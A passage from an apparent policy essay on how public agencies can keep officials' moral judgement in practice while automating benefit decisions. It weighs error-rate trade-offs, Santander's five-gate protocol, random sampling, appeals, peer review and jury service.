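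Models can be noisy too. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing a question's format could lead a model to a wildly different reading of a legal text. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The type of question may explain some of the difference in results, since the choice-of-law problem had an answer that followed from the rules, whereas *Not ready for the bench* concerns how an ordinary speaker would understand a text. Newer models may be steadier, but an agency would need to check this on its own claims by asking the same question in several ways.

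A ruling can follow legal doctrine and still be unjust, as the Dutch childcare rulings showed. But sympathy isn't necessarily a good guide to justice, because while it may help a judge see that a rule is cruel, it may also just lead her to favour a defendant who reminds her of her nephew. Posner and Saran's experiment can't distinguish between these two effects.

### People and AI together

Having staff decide with the software's advice may not free an agency from the choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The same researchers found a similar pattern with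 mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024).

The loss is probably somewhat overstated, because luck may explain part of the lead of whichever side did better in an experiment. The experiments also varied widely, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. But the result implies worse decisions for claimants if an agency has software advise its staff where the software alone would do better. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that dividing the work may not be the cause. Their analysis doesn't establish whether people who work this way keep their skills.

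### When practice repays its cost in errors

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its software gets 8 percent wrong and its staff get 12 percent wrong. To keep the staff in practice, the agency gives them 5,000 of the claims each year. They get 600 wrong, where the software would have got 400 wrong, so this arrangement causes 200 extra wrong decisions a year, or 2,000 in ten years.

Suppose that once in those ten years the software fails and wrongly decides 40,000 claims. The practice prevents at least as many errors as it causes if trained staff prevent at least 2,000 of these, or 5 percent. If the wrong decisions are spread evenly over a year, the staff have to get the software stopped about eighteen days sooner than anyone else would have.

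In general, the share they must prevent is *n*(*h* − *s*)*T* / *F*. Here *n* is the number of claims the staff decide each year, *h* and *s* are the error rates of the humans and the system, *T* is the number of years between failures, and *F* is the number of wrong decisions in a failure. With 5,000 claims a year and one failure of 40,000 every ten years, the answer changes with the error rates:

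| Staff error rate | Software error rate | Effect of practice on wrong decisions each year | Share of the 40,000 that staff must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 200 more | 5% |
| 9% | 8% | 50 more | 1.25% |
| 12% | 2% | 500 more | 12.5% |
| 6% | 8% | 100 fewer | none |

If the staff make better decisions than the automated system, as in the last row, the objection no longer applies. Claimants who get a human decision are then better off, and the agency has to explain why it gives the staff only 5,000 claims, which it could do only by citing money or speed.

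The human-run office may also protect its own claimants from the software's failure, a benefit the calculation leaves out. If the software wrongly decides 40,000 of its 95,000 claims that year, it would have got about 2,100 of the staff's 5,000 wrong at the same rate. The staff get 600 wrong, which avoids about 1,500 errors, while their practice causes 1,800 extra errors over the other nine years. To make up the difference of about 300, they need to prevent less than 1 percent of the software's 40,000 errors. There is no such benefit if the staff share the software's fault, as they did in the manual version of Robodebt.

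The hardest number to estimate is how many wrong decisions the staff would prevent. Tribunal members recognised the fault in Robodebt within months, but the department continued the scheme for more than two years. If an agency ignores its staff, the right estimate may be zero, in which case no amount of practice is worthwhile. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, so an agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment should count the two separately.

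### What the agency owes the people judged

Even if practice prevents more wrong decisions than it causes, most of the people who get the extra wrong decisions are not the people it protects. Choosing at random which claims humans decide would make this fairer. Each claimant in the example would have a one in twenty chance of a human decision, which adds 0.2 percentage points to her risk of a wrong result. She might reasonably accept that in exchange for protection against a year in which the software gets two claims in five wrong. This argument fails if the human-run office always serves the same poor district.

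The agency could also ask for consent to a human decision. Some people would choose one even after learning the error rates, and Susienka would want them to have that choice in grave cases. But someone who needs money for food this week will probably take whichever decision comes first. Volunteers may also have unusual claims, so the staff would practise on an unrepresentative sample.

Compensation and a fast appeal both depend on somebody finding the mistake. The agency could run the software on each claim after an official has decided it, and have a second official review any disagreement before the letter goes out. This would catch some of the 600 errors and give the first official the feedback that bail judges lack. It would not catch mistakes that both the staff and the software make. If the second official always accepted the software's result, the software would in effect be deciding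 the claims. Compensation is a better answer for small benefit claims than for bail, because money can make up for a late payment but can't give back a lost home or a week in jail.

The agency could also leave decisions to people where the accuracy gap is small. Although the average gap is four points, staff may do as well as the software on some kinds of claim, and some officials may do better than it, as the best tenth of judges did in Angelova's city. Giving those claims to those officials would harm claimants much less. But if the agency measures accuracy against past decisions, the gap will look largest wherever staff have started to depart from an unjust rule, and the agency would then take those claims away from them. This approach would also tend to exclude beginners, who are likely to make the most mistakes but most need the practice.

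An official could start with non-binding decisions, where she decides a claim but only the software's answer takes effect. Her mistakes wouldn't affect the claimant, though she may take less care if she knows that. Once her error rate came close to the software's, she could move on to binding decisions. If the software keeps improving, some officials may never get close enough.

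## Choosing which decisions stay with people

When software is more accurate than officials, having officials decide cases to stay in practice means more errors for claimants. An agency should therefore keep people on decisions that teach them something they would otherwise stop learning. It can first ask whether a decision depends on contested values or on a clear rule, because applying a clear rule gives people little moral practice. It then needs to know whether the norm behind the decision is still changing, how serious and reversible the outcome is, whether people use the same skill elsewhere, and whether the routine cases train people for the hard ones.

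### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000) gives a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit as an example of a rule, because one fact settles whether the driver broke it. A law against driving faster than is reasonable would be a standard, and a court would have to apply that general principle to the rain and traffic that day. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever decides the case gives a standard its content afterwards.

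Rules take work to write but make each later case quick to decide. They can also be crude. A rule that denied a grant to anyone whose account received more than a set amount would exclude a relative who had collected money for a funeral. A standard that denied grants to anyone with "other means of support" would leave an official to decide whether the funeral money counts.

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argued that AI could apply unambiguous rules but was badly suited to weighing values. Current language models can apply a standard to a case file, so this distinction no longer marks the limit of what software can do. But it still helps an agency find decisions that require someone to settle a question of value.

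Even a clear rule can hide such questions. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. Those told to follow the letter of the law wrote software that issued an average of 498 tickets, while those told to follow its intent averaged 1.5 tickets for the same driving. The programmers had to decide whether to ignore small infractions and whether several violations close together counted as one. Ticket counts also varied widely within the letter-of-the-law group, with a standard deviation of 453. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public and the courts can't review.

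An agency can't tell from the statute alone whether a decision depends on values. To find out, it could have several officials decide the same thirty files separately, then agree on the facts and decide again. If they no longer disagree, the original disagreement was probably about the facts, or was only noise. If they still disagree and each can explain why, the decision probably depends on values. Agreement among officials alone is weaker evidence, so claimants' representatives should decide some of the files too.

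The agency might also rewrite the standard as a rule and then declare the decision fit for software. Somebody would still have to settle the value question, though only once for everybody. Duncan Kennedy, in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, connects a preference for rules with individualism and a preference for standards with altruism, which would make the choice between a rule and a standard partly a moral one. The agency would still need people who see the cases that the new rule handles badly.

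### Codified and equitable justice

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish two ideals of judging in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). Codified justice favours standard procedures that treat similar facts alike, while equitable justice leaves room for discretion and moral judgement about the person in the case. Real courts mix the two. Codified justice is older than AI, and Jotwell's review of the article mentions the grids that American agencies use for disability benefits and the federal sentencing guidelines.

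Legislators sometimes have good reasons for choosing codified justice. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) reports that the American Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 took away most of federal judges' discretion, and that some liberal legislators supported it because they wanted less arbitrary sentences. The resulting sentencing grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply it.

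In football, according to the Jotwell account, video evidence generally settles whether a team has scored but is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off. The reviewer suggests that the referee decides these because the consequences are severe, but a goal matters at least as much as a penalty. The type of question seems a better explanation, because a referee who punishes a violent tackle has to judge what is fair as well as establish facts such as the position of the ball.

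Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to change which ideal of justice people prefer. Codified justice is cheap, and firms that sell AI have a reason to advertise the failings of human judges, many of which are real. After ten years with such a system, an agency's managers may regard discretion as a defect. They would then be poorly placed to judge whether a decision needs discretion, so the agency should ask that question before it automates.

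### Norms that are still changing

Human courts revise their values partly by accident, as judges change their minds with age and new judges replace them. Software trained on past rulings has no such turnover, and van Grunsven argues that lawmakers might also start writing laws to suit it. Crootof adds that putting a rule into an algorithm gives the rule a new kind of permanence. Even if the software is easy to revise, an agency may put off a change because it has built its forms, budgets and staffing around the old rule.

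An agency can look for signs that a norm is unsettled. Tribunals may disagree about it, or officials may grant more exceptions each year.

A changing norm is not always a reason to leave a decision with people. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Over the next ten years, employers won 92 percent of the court cases, according to figures van Grunsven cites. Some of those claims may have been weak, but van Grunsven treats the figure as evidence that judges can undo a legislature's moral progress. Officials' discretion helps a norm improve when they are learning from cases that the law is unjust, but it may preserve the old norm when the legislature has already changed it and officials are resisting the change.

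### Grave and irreversible outcomes

Susienka's argument about respect implies that people have a claim to a human decider when a grave decision is made about them. But grave decisions are the worst ones for beginners to practise on, because mistakes in them do the most harm.

Considering whether a decision can be reversed helps to resolve this conflict. A colleague can correct a wrongly refused food grant within days, but nobody can undo the year a child spent away from her parents because of a family court's mistake. Beginners should therefore start with decisions that the institution can quickly correct before moving to irreversible ones. The seriousness of a decision, which the EU's AI Act reflects in its list of high-risk uses, does not by itself show that the decision is suitable for people to practise on.

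### Skills that people use elsewhere

Suppose a benefits agency decides whether tenants had a good reason for falling behind on their rent. Housing officers and debt advisers make much the same judgement. If they keep doing so, the agency can automate its own decisions with less risk that the skill will disappear. But the housing office may be relying on the benefits agency to preserve the skill, so somebody has to look at all the institutions together before any of them automates.

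Some philosophers think that certain skills deserve protection even if they are common. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, takes its argument from the philosophy of education. According to the paper, there is nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but there is something wrong with asking a language model whom to date or having it write one's first academic essay. People should avoid losing "fundamental skills" because these skills make up a person's or a community's autonomy.

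The paper includes the general capacities people need to make informed decisions throughout their lives, and the skills a community needs to reach and maintain democratic decisions. It also includes skills that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition and value-based decision-making. It supports the view with arguments about unhealthy dependence and the value of autonomy, and with the case of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can knock out electronics. The remaining argument is based on the right to an open future, an idea philosophers usually apply to children, whose options adults should not close off before the children can choose for themselves.

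The claim that AI can't simulate moral judgement is the weakest part of the argument. Language models already give moral advice that people follow, and this part would fail if the models' judgements became as good as those of careful people. Moral judgement would still belong on the list on grounds of autonomy, because people need it to run their own lives and to govern themselves together.

The approach identifies which skills people should keep more clearly than which offices they should keep running. It gives schools a reason to teach every pupil to argue about what is fair, but it offers a benefits agency less guidance, because citizens can practise democratic decision-making in juries, unions and local councils while software handles their claims. The case for leaving a hardship decision to people is stronger if it uses a fundamental skill in a setting that few others know, as when an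 official understands how families pay for funerals.

### Routine cases that train people

The final criterion can justify keeping some cases with people that the first would give to software. In *Deskilling on the Job*, danah boyd points out that junior lawyers do dreadfully boring work that doesn't require a law degree. A firm could automate much of it, but she asks where the profession would then get the senior lawyers who do what machines can't.

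Whether a routine decision should stay with people depends on what it teaches them. Reading ordinary leases prepares a lawyer for an unusual one, but numbering their pages doesn't. An agency can ask its best officials which easy files taught them to recognise the hard ones, then test their answers by giving some recruits those files and others a different kind. It should keep only as many of the useful files as it needs to train recruits, and let software decide the other easy ones.

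### Santander's five-gate protocol

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, describe a protocol for calculating whether to automate a role. They think ordinary calculations of cost and error rates miss what an organisation loses over time. The role has to pass five tests, called gates, and the assessment stops at the first failure.

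| Gate | What the assessor scores | Needed to pass | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving compared with the present cost | At least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | Loss of judgement that people gain from experience | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | Exposure if automated systems fail | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4. Regulation | Risk that the law requires human oversight, now or later | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
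| 5. Trust | Damage to relationships, reputation and staff morale | Below 0.70 | Augment |
| Final check | Weighted average of gates 2 to 5 | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" means that a person keeps the role, "augment" means that AI assists and a person decides, and "hybrid" means that AI does the work and a person supervises. The fourth outcome, "automate", applies to a role that passes every test, and the organisation reassesses that role every quarter.

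The final check is a weighted average, with weights of 0.30 each for tacit knowledge and regulation, 0.25 for resilience and 0.15 for trust. It is meant to catch roles with several moderate risks. For example, a role that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every gate but fail this check.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tried the protocol on four invented profiles of back-office roles. Invoice entry passed every check, with an average score of 0.10. First response to failures in the bank's computer systems stayed with people because of resilience (0.82), and senior review of system design stayed with them because of tacit knowledge (0.80). Coaching for managers became an "augment" role because of trust (0.83).

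A series of safe-looking decisions can still leave a process with no people in it, so the protocol also measures automation density:

*density = minutes spent on automated tasks ÷ minutes spent on all tasks*

A density of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless a regulator requires human involvement in at least one of the tasks. In the paper's example, a loan application has five tasks of equal length. If the bank automates all five, the density is 1.00 and the warning appears. If a person supervises the underwriting because the law requires it, the density is 0.80, but the exception applies and there is no warning.

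### Scoring a hardship decision

Suppose an agency uses the protocol for decisions about emergency hardship payments, and automation would save more than 15 percent. At gate 2, the agency needs three numbers between 0 and 1. Codifiability measures how fully people can write down the judgement. Irreversibility measures how hard the skill would be to rebuild, not whether the agency can undo a wrong refusal. Criticality measures the harm from errors and how many other tasks depend on the decision.

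The agency scores codifiability at 0.2, irreversibility at 0.8 and criticality at 0.9. The formula subtracts codifiability from 1, because knowledge that people can't write down is easier to lose:

*0.4 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.83*

This is above the 0.70 limit, so the agency keeps the human role and doesn't score the remaining gates.

Those numbers are based on more concrete ratings. The ratings could describe, for example, a decision that needs the highest level of expert judgement, where 60 percent of cases are exceptions and the documentation scores two out of five. Officials need eight years' experience and 18 months' training to make the decision, and only a few people have the knowledge. Errors are critical, and four other tasks depend on the result.

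Now suppose the agency has its hardship officials write full reasons for their decisions, which raises documentation to five out of five. The agency also spreads the knowledge among many more officials and finds a way to train them in 12 months. These changes lower the tacit-knowledge score to 0.68, so the role passes gate 2. If the role scores 0.5 on each of the other three risks, the final average is 0.55 and the protocol recommends automation.

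Each of these changes made the office better at moral judgement and at teaching it, but together they removed its protection. A skill counts as safer under the score when people can document it and teach it quickly. That makes some sense if the agency might need to train replacements later, but it can't train them quickly once the teachers have left. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose an extension that raises the tacit-knowledge risk by 0.03 a year, which would send this role back for assessment after one year. Their software doesn't yet include the extension, and the officials may have found other jobs by then.

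### What the protocol leaves out

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and limits come from discussions among the lab's own experts in early 2026, not from data on what happened after organisations automated. They are still working on a test against past decisions. They report that the limits could rise by at least 14 percent without changing the result for any of their four roles, but those roles are invented and none scored close to a limit. They have not yet measured whether two assessors would rate the same role the same way.

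The protocol also reflects its origin in a bank. One part of the regulation score measures the consequences for the customer, and 40 percent of it depends on whether the decision involves credit. Using sensitive personal data to refuse a loan gets the maximum of 1.0, while using the same data to refuse someone money for food gets 0.44. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that public agencies would have to recalibrate the numbers, and that an institution could adjust them to justify cuts it already wanted. They propose recording and approving every change.

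None of the gates measures moral competence, and recalibrating them would not change that. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that people's ability to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation can't be codified. If so, the codifiability rating would pick up some moral skill, but it would also pick up a system designer's feel for software and miss moral judgements that officials can explain well. Giving reasons is part of moral competence, so a useful measure shouldn't mark people down for good explanations.

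Automation density has a similar problem. It counts only tasks labelled "automate", so a process in which AI does everything and people supervise every step has a density of zero, even though no person decides a case.

A moral gate could use the test with the thirty files. A role would fail if officials still disagreed about the files after agreeing on the facts, and few people elsewhere made the same kind of judgement. This gate should be separate from the average, because otherwise a low score for regulation could cancel out the moral result.

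The improved hardship office would fail this gate, so the agency would not automate the whole role. But the original protocol produces one result for the entire role, and preserving moral competence may require people to decide only some cases. The agency therefore needs another option, where officials decide a share of hardship claims and software decides the rest. It would also have to give officials the time and authority to reach their own decisions, which the label "hybrid" does not guarantee.

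Managers or unions could abuse a rule that reserves moral decisions for people by calling every task a moral one. The label would be easy to defend because nearly all office work affects somebody, and people can learn a little from almost any of it.

### A decision that software should make

Suppose the law adds ten dollars a week to a pension when the pensioner turns eighty. Officials could check each date of birth and approve each increase by hand. They might learn to be careful, and might think about old age while they did it.

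But the rule is clear, and arguments about whether eighty is the right age belong in parliament. Comparing two dates doesn't use any moral skill at risk of being lost, or prepare anyone for a hardship case. If officials made the comparison themselves, they would miss some birthdays, and some pensioners would wait for money the law already gives them. The agency could pay them later, but the delay would have no benefit.

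An official who handles a pension might notice that a widow can't afford to heat her home. That is a good reason to have officials visit pensioners, but a poor reason to have them check birthdays for an age-based increase. Software that pays the increase would give them more time for visits. *Not All That Can Be Automated Should Be Automated* (Frimpong, 2025) generally favours restraint in using AI, but calls restraint that is only symbolic "performative minimalism".

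The software should still pass some pensioners' cases to a person. A refugee may have no birth certificate, or two documents with different birth dates. An official then has to decide what evidence is fair to expect from someone who fled home sixty years ago.

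## Choosing how human and automated processes work side by side

An agency that wants people to decide some hardship claims must choose how to assign claims to them. It could let applicants ask for a person, select claims at random, have people decide appeals, or reserve certain offices or kinds of claim for them. It could also give some decisions to panels of ordinary citizens, or let software decide everything and pay staff to stand by in case the software fails. These arrangements give people very different amounts and kinds of practice at deciding claims.

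| Arrangement | Who decides | What they practise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in human track | Officials, for applicants who ask | Whole cases, from people who wanted a person | Enough staff to meet a demand nobody can predict |
| Random sample | Officials, for a random share of claims | The ordinary mix of cases | Any extra errors, which fall on the people in the sample |
| Appeal | Officials or tribunal members, after software refuses | Disputed cases and written reasons | Delay and effort for the applicant |
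| Reserved offices or kinds of case | Officials, for every case there | Whole cases every day, alongside colleagues | Full staffing |
| Standby staff | Software, until it fails | Drills, if the agency runs them | Wages for people who mostly wait |
| Citizens' panel | Ordinary people, chosen much like jurors | Weighing a case and arguing about it, usually once | Pay, preparation and a lot of time per case |

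### Letting applicants choose a person

An opt-in track fits Susienka's argument about respect, because anyone with a grave case can choose a human decision. But only applicants who know about the track can use it. An agency that wants to save money can mention the option only deep in a help page, much as Robodebt's designers left a telephone number off their letters. Applicants with a lawyer or a debt adviser will find it anyway. Advisers will also learn which claims the software tends to refuse and steer those toward a person, so officials may see many claims involving irregular earnings and hardly any involving a simple job loss.

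Staffing the track is difficult too. Suppose an official can decide 800 claims a year. If 2 percent of 100,000 applicants ask for a person, the agency needs two or three officials, and if 20 percent ask, it needs 25. If it hires too few, a queue will form and put off anyone who needs money this week. Managers can then report that few applicants want a human decision. To avoid this, the agency could put the choice on the application form and promise the same waiting time either way, but it would have to pay for some idle staff.

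### Appeals

Someone who appeals has already lost once and may wait months for her money. Hearing appeals is excellent practice, because there are arguments on both sides and the loser will read the reasons closely. Carney's ruling against income averaging came from this kind of work.

But appeals supply only contested cases, which give a distorted picture of the rest. Suppose software refuses 10,000 claims and is wrong about 800 of them. If half the people it wrongly refused appeal, and one in twenty of the others do, the tribunal hears 400 wrong refusals and 460 correct ones. Its members will think the software gets almost half its refusals wrong, when the true figure is 8 percent. They also won't see the easy approvals, which teach a new official what an ordinary claim looks like, or the payments the software should have refused, because nobody appeals against those.

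People need a right of appeal whatever else the agency does, so giving staff practice through appeals takes few extra resources. But hearing appeals is a poor substitute for deciding claims from the start.

### Reserved offices and kinds of case

A reserved office comes closest to what the Australian team meant by keeping human-operated systems, and it offers more than the other arrangements. Its officials decide every claim they receive, easy or hard, and some will meet the same applicants again. Recruits can work beside people who have done the job for years.

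If human officials decide cases in only one district, applicants there bear any extra errors. Moving the duty to a different district every few years would share the burden, but it would also break up the teams that pass on the skill. If the agency instead reserves one kind of case for officials, such as emergency hardship, everyone with that kind of claim gets the same procedure wherever they live. The officials then see only hardship claims, so the agency may need to give recruits some simpler claims as well.

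Work reserved for people can disappear without anyone deciding to end it. The agency might let software sort the hardship claims, then summarise the files, then suggest an amount, until the official only has to agree. An opinion piece in Social Europe warns of this and argues that institutions should decide deliberately and in advance which work people will keep. A reserved office also does little good elsewhere if the people who run the software never ask the officials there what they have learned.

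### Standby staff

Standby staff are like Bainbridge's plant operators, who no longer did the job they had to take over in an emergency. Standby staff are also easy to cut. Writing about replacing staff with AI in general, Social Europe points out that the savings appear immediately, while a later manager has to deal with the lost capacity.

An agency with 100,000 claims a year receives about 1,900 a week. If each official can decide 16 a week, the agency would need 120 officials to replace the software, and no agency that automated to save money will pay 120 people to wait. Ten officials could decide 160 claims a week, so the plan for a software failure has to reserve them for new applicants who have nothing to live on and include something simple for everyone else, such as repeating last month's payments. The ten would be much more useful if they already decided claims, either in an office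 reserved for human decisions or from a random sample, so standby is better as an extra duty for working officials than as a separate job.

### Random samples

The Australian team proposed having software send people a random share of claims, because people who only oversee an automated system become complacent, but requiring their input at every stage defeats the purpose of automating. Random sampling gives people the ordinary mix of claims, and applicants don't have to know about the arrangement or complain to be included. Managers can't use it to offload files they find awkward. The sample also lets the agency estimate how often people and software would disagree about the claims that no person sees.

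A simple random sample works badly for rare cases. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 claims involve funeral money. A 5 percent sample would contain about ten of them, and if fifty officials shared the sample, most would go a year without seeing one. The Australian National University plan calls for a sample of the different kinds of decisions, which suggests sampling the rare kinds more heavily. If the agency sampled half the funeral claims, each official would see about two a year. Applicants with funeral money would then have a one in two chance of a human decision, compared with about one in twenty for everyone else. The agency could defend that difference if the software is least reliable on those claims.

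The draw itself is harder to defend to the people in it. Two people with identical bank statements could apply on the same morning and go through different procedures, and perhaps get different answers, because of a random number. The one who loses can fairly complain that the state should treat like cases alike.

Human agencies already fall well short of that standard. A 2013 report, cited in a 2016 article on inconsistent officials by law professor Daniel Ho and Seattle food safety manager Becky Elias, found that approval rates among judges hearing American disability claims ranged from 4 to 98 percent. An applicant whose claim goes to whichever judge is free is already in a lottery. That doesn't make sampling fair, but someone who objects to it on this ground should also object to most human decision-making.

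If thirty children have an equal claim to ten school places, a lottery gives each the same chance. An official's time is also scarce, so a lottery can share it fairly when a human decision is an advantage, perhaps because the applicant can explain her deposits. But if officials make more mistakes than the software, a human decision is a burden, and the lottery is more like a military draft. Just as a government that drafts people fairly must still justify the war, the agency would still have to show that having officials decide some cases prevents enough errors to justify the ones it causes.

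Medical trials offer another defence of random assignment. Doctors may assign patients to two treatments at random while experts are unsure which is better, because they aren't knowingly giving any patient the worse one. Ho and Elias make a related argument that government bureaucracies often make large and costly changes anyway, so they might as well try a change on a random group first to find out whether it works. An agency that doesn't know whether its software or its officials decide hardship claims better could treat the random sample as such a trial.

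But doctors stop a trial when one treatment proves clearly better. Once the software is clearly better, the agency can no longer justify the draw by uncertainty and has only the argument about sharing a burden. Patients in trials also usually consent, but consent means little when an applicant needs the money. At the least, the agency should tell applicants about the draw and give everyone the same right of appeal.

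For benefits, the agency could also pay a claim whenever either the official or the software approves it. People drawn for the sample would then get an extra chance of success, and none would do worse than if software alone had decided. But the agency would make more overpayments. An official's refusal would also take effect only if the software agreed, so she would have less reason to agonise over it. This rule can't work in a custody dispute, where any decision for one parent goes against the other.

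### Decisions that take effect and decisions that don't

Non-binding decisions never reach applicants, so an official's mistakes don't harm them, and the practice takes only staff time. But officials may learn partly from being responsible for what they decide. An official who knows that her refusal will reach a family may check the deposits in their application again, and she may remember the family if a tribunal later finds that she was wrong. She has less reason to do either if her decisions reach no one.

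No one seems to have compared the two kinds of practice in a benefits office. The nearest evidence is about juries. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues matched court records with voting records in eight American counties to find out whether serving on a jury makes people more likely to vote. Of the 13,237 jurors, some reached a verdict, some deadlocked, and some were alternates, who hear the evidence in case another juror drops out but don't join the deliberation. Others sat on trials that ended early, for instance because the parties settled, and they were the comparison group.

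Among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections, jurors who reached a verdict in a criminal trial later voted about 4 percentage points more often than the comparison group. For jurors who deadlocked, the difference was about 7 points. Alternates showed no clear effect. Deadlocked juries had deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached a verdict. Gastil and colleagues think deliberation explains the higher turnout.

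If so, an official might learn from a decision that never takes effect, as long as she has to argue it through with colleagues. But the deadlocked jurors also had responsibility, because they believed while arguing that their verdict would send somebody to prison or set him free. The alternates had neither the argument nor the responsibility, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The result for jurors who reached a verdict passed only a lenient statistical test, and the gap between them and the alternates could easily be chance.

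An agency could keep officials responsible for some decisions and still limit the harm from their mistakes. Each official might decide twenty files, knowing that five of her decisions will take effect but not which five. She would have to treat every file as real, but only a quarter of the applicants would be exposed to her errors.

Non-binding practice decisions raise a further difficulty if the official talks to applicants, which she must do to learn what forms don't cover. Suppose she phones an applicant and hears about a funeral the form didn't ask about, while the software is refusing the grant. She can't decently treat her own decision as an exercise and let the refusal stand. She needs a way to stop it, but once she has one, her decisions are no longer entirely non-binding. Practising on old files avoids this problem but leaves out the conversation with the applicant.

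### Keeping moral judgement in daily work

None of these arrangements guarantees that the people who decide cases will do so thoughtfully. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka studied front-line public workers, whom he calls street-level bureaucrats, and spent eight months as a receptionist in an anti-poverty agency, according to Sager's *Book Review* (2018). In *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017), he describes three ways such workers go wrong. Some become indifferent, while others become enforcers or caregivers.

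All three could mishandle the funeral file. The indifferent official sees deposits above the limit and refuses. The enforcer suspects that the applicant invented the funeral. The caregiver pays at once and spends the afternoon helping with the burial costs while eleven other people wait. The agency does owe people speed, honest use of public money and kindness, but each of these officials attends to only one of those duties and has stopped weighing it against the others.

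Zacka's *Bureaucracy and Moral Agency* (2014) argues that workers face conflicting demands that no one can fully satisfy, and cope by gradually settling into a simpler view of the job. It attributes this more to the daily pressure of the work than to any flaw in the workers. In a 2018 account of the book, Zacka calls this response moral specialisation, in which people narrow their role until they can live up to it.

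This complicates the case for practice, because an official who decides sixty claims a day for ten years may be learning to be indifferent. Zacka's remedy is a set of everyday habits, which he thinks will do more than telling officials to be virtuous. Workers can watch for signs that they are hardening and adjust how involved they get. An enforcer might notice, for example, that she has disbelieved everyone she has seen that afternoon. These habits take time that rushed officials won't have.

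Zacka also thinks some specialisation is useful, as long as people specialise in different ways and answer to one another. A suspicious official and a kind one who discuss their cases can correct each other. Officials would struggle to do this if the agency spread its random sample among people who work alone. Zacka's evidence comes from close observation, mainly of one agency, and he did not test whether any of these habits leads to better decisions.

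Ho and Elias ran a randomised trial in which officials examined each other's work, though the officials were food inspectors. The trial began in 2014 with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. Half the inspectors were randomly assigned to peer review, and each spent one day a week for sixteen weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns conducting inspections, and both scored the violations independently. *Does Peer Review Work?*, the fuller account, adds that the pairs then deliberated about their differences. The department used the disagreements to choose training topics.

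Inspectors who saw identical conditions in the same restaurant disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time. Peer review raised the number of violations they detected by 17 to 19 percent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent. Staff reported learning from each other, although the department had feared they would resent criticism. Three inspectors said they had learned from an experienced colleague, Ray Solis, to ask deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer can look clean and still be dirty inside.

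More citations aren't necessarily more accurate ones, and because the inspectors got both joint visits and extra training, the trial can't show which helped. Some of an inspector's skill is technical rather than moral, such as knowing where bacteria collect in a slicer, but inspectors also have to judge how serious a risk is and when a warning is enough, which is closer to what a benefits official does. One inspector said that people who go out alone "can get stuck in our own way of thinking", which is a fair description of what happens to Zacka's enforcers.

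Judges have tried something similar with plainly moral decisions. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss the sentences they were about to impose. According to Ho and Elias, one of these judges, Theodore Levin, reported that the meetings affected a third of cases. Nobody measured whether the sentences became more just.

Peer review takes staff time. If a pair of inspectors covers only as many restaurants in a day as one would alone, working in pairs one day a week reduces the number of inspections by about a tenth. An agency should also be careful about what it uses peer review to achieve. Ho and Elias count greater consistency as a success, whereas Zacka wants colleagues to keep somewhat different outlooks. Peer review should resolve disagreements that arise because one official has misread the rules. But if two officials disagree about whether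 money left over from a funeral should count as income, the agency would do better to record both views and send them to whoever writes the rule.

### Juries and citizens' assemblies

A society's moral competence also depends on people who aren't officials. Alexis de Tocqueville called the American jury "a gratuitous public school ever open" in *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, a passage from *Democracy in America* (1835). He thought its greatest advantage was forming the judgement of the people who served on it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill similarly argued that a private citizen who takes part in public business, even rarely, has to weigh interests other than his own and apply principles that serve the general good.

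Jury service has been described as moral practice, but it isn't obvious that jurors come away with better moral judgement. According to Albert Dzur's *Democracy's "Free School"*, Tocqueville expected jurors to learn about the law, deal with lawyers, and leave with greater respect for political institutions. That respect could even make people slower to object when an institution is wrong.

For a long time there was little evidence on whether civic participation leads to more of it. The political theorists Carole Pateman and Jane Mansbridge both doubted that anyone could design a suitable test, according to The Jury Expert. Mansbridge thought the effect was likely but hard to demonstrate persuasively. It is even harder to test whether participation makes people morally better, because researchers have no record of good judgement comparable to a count of votes.

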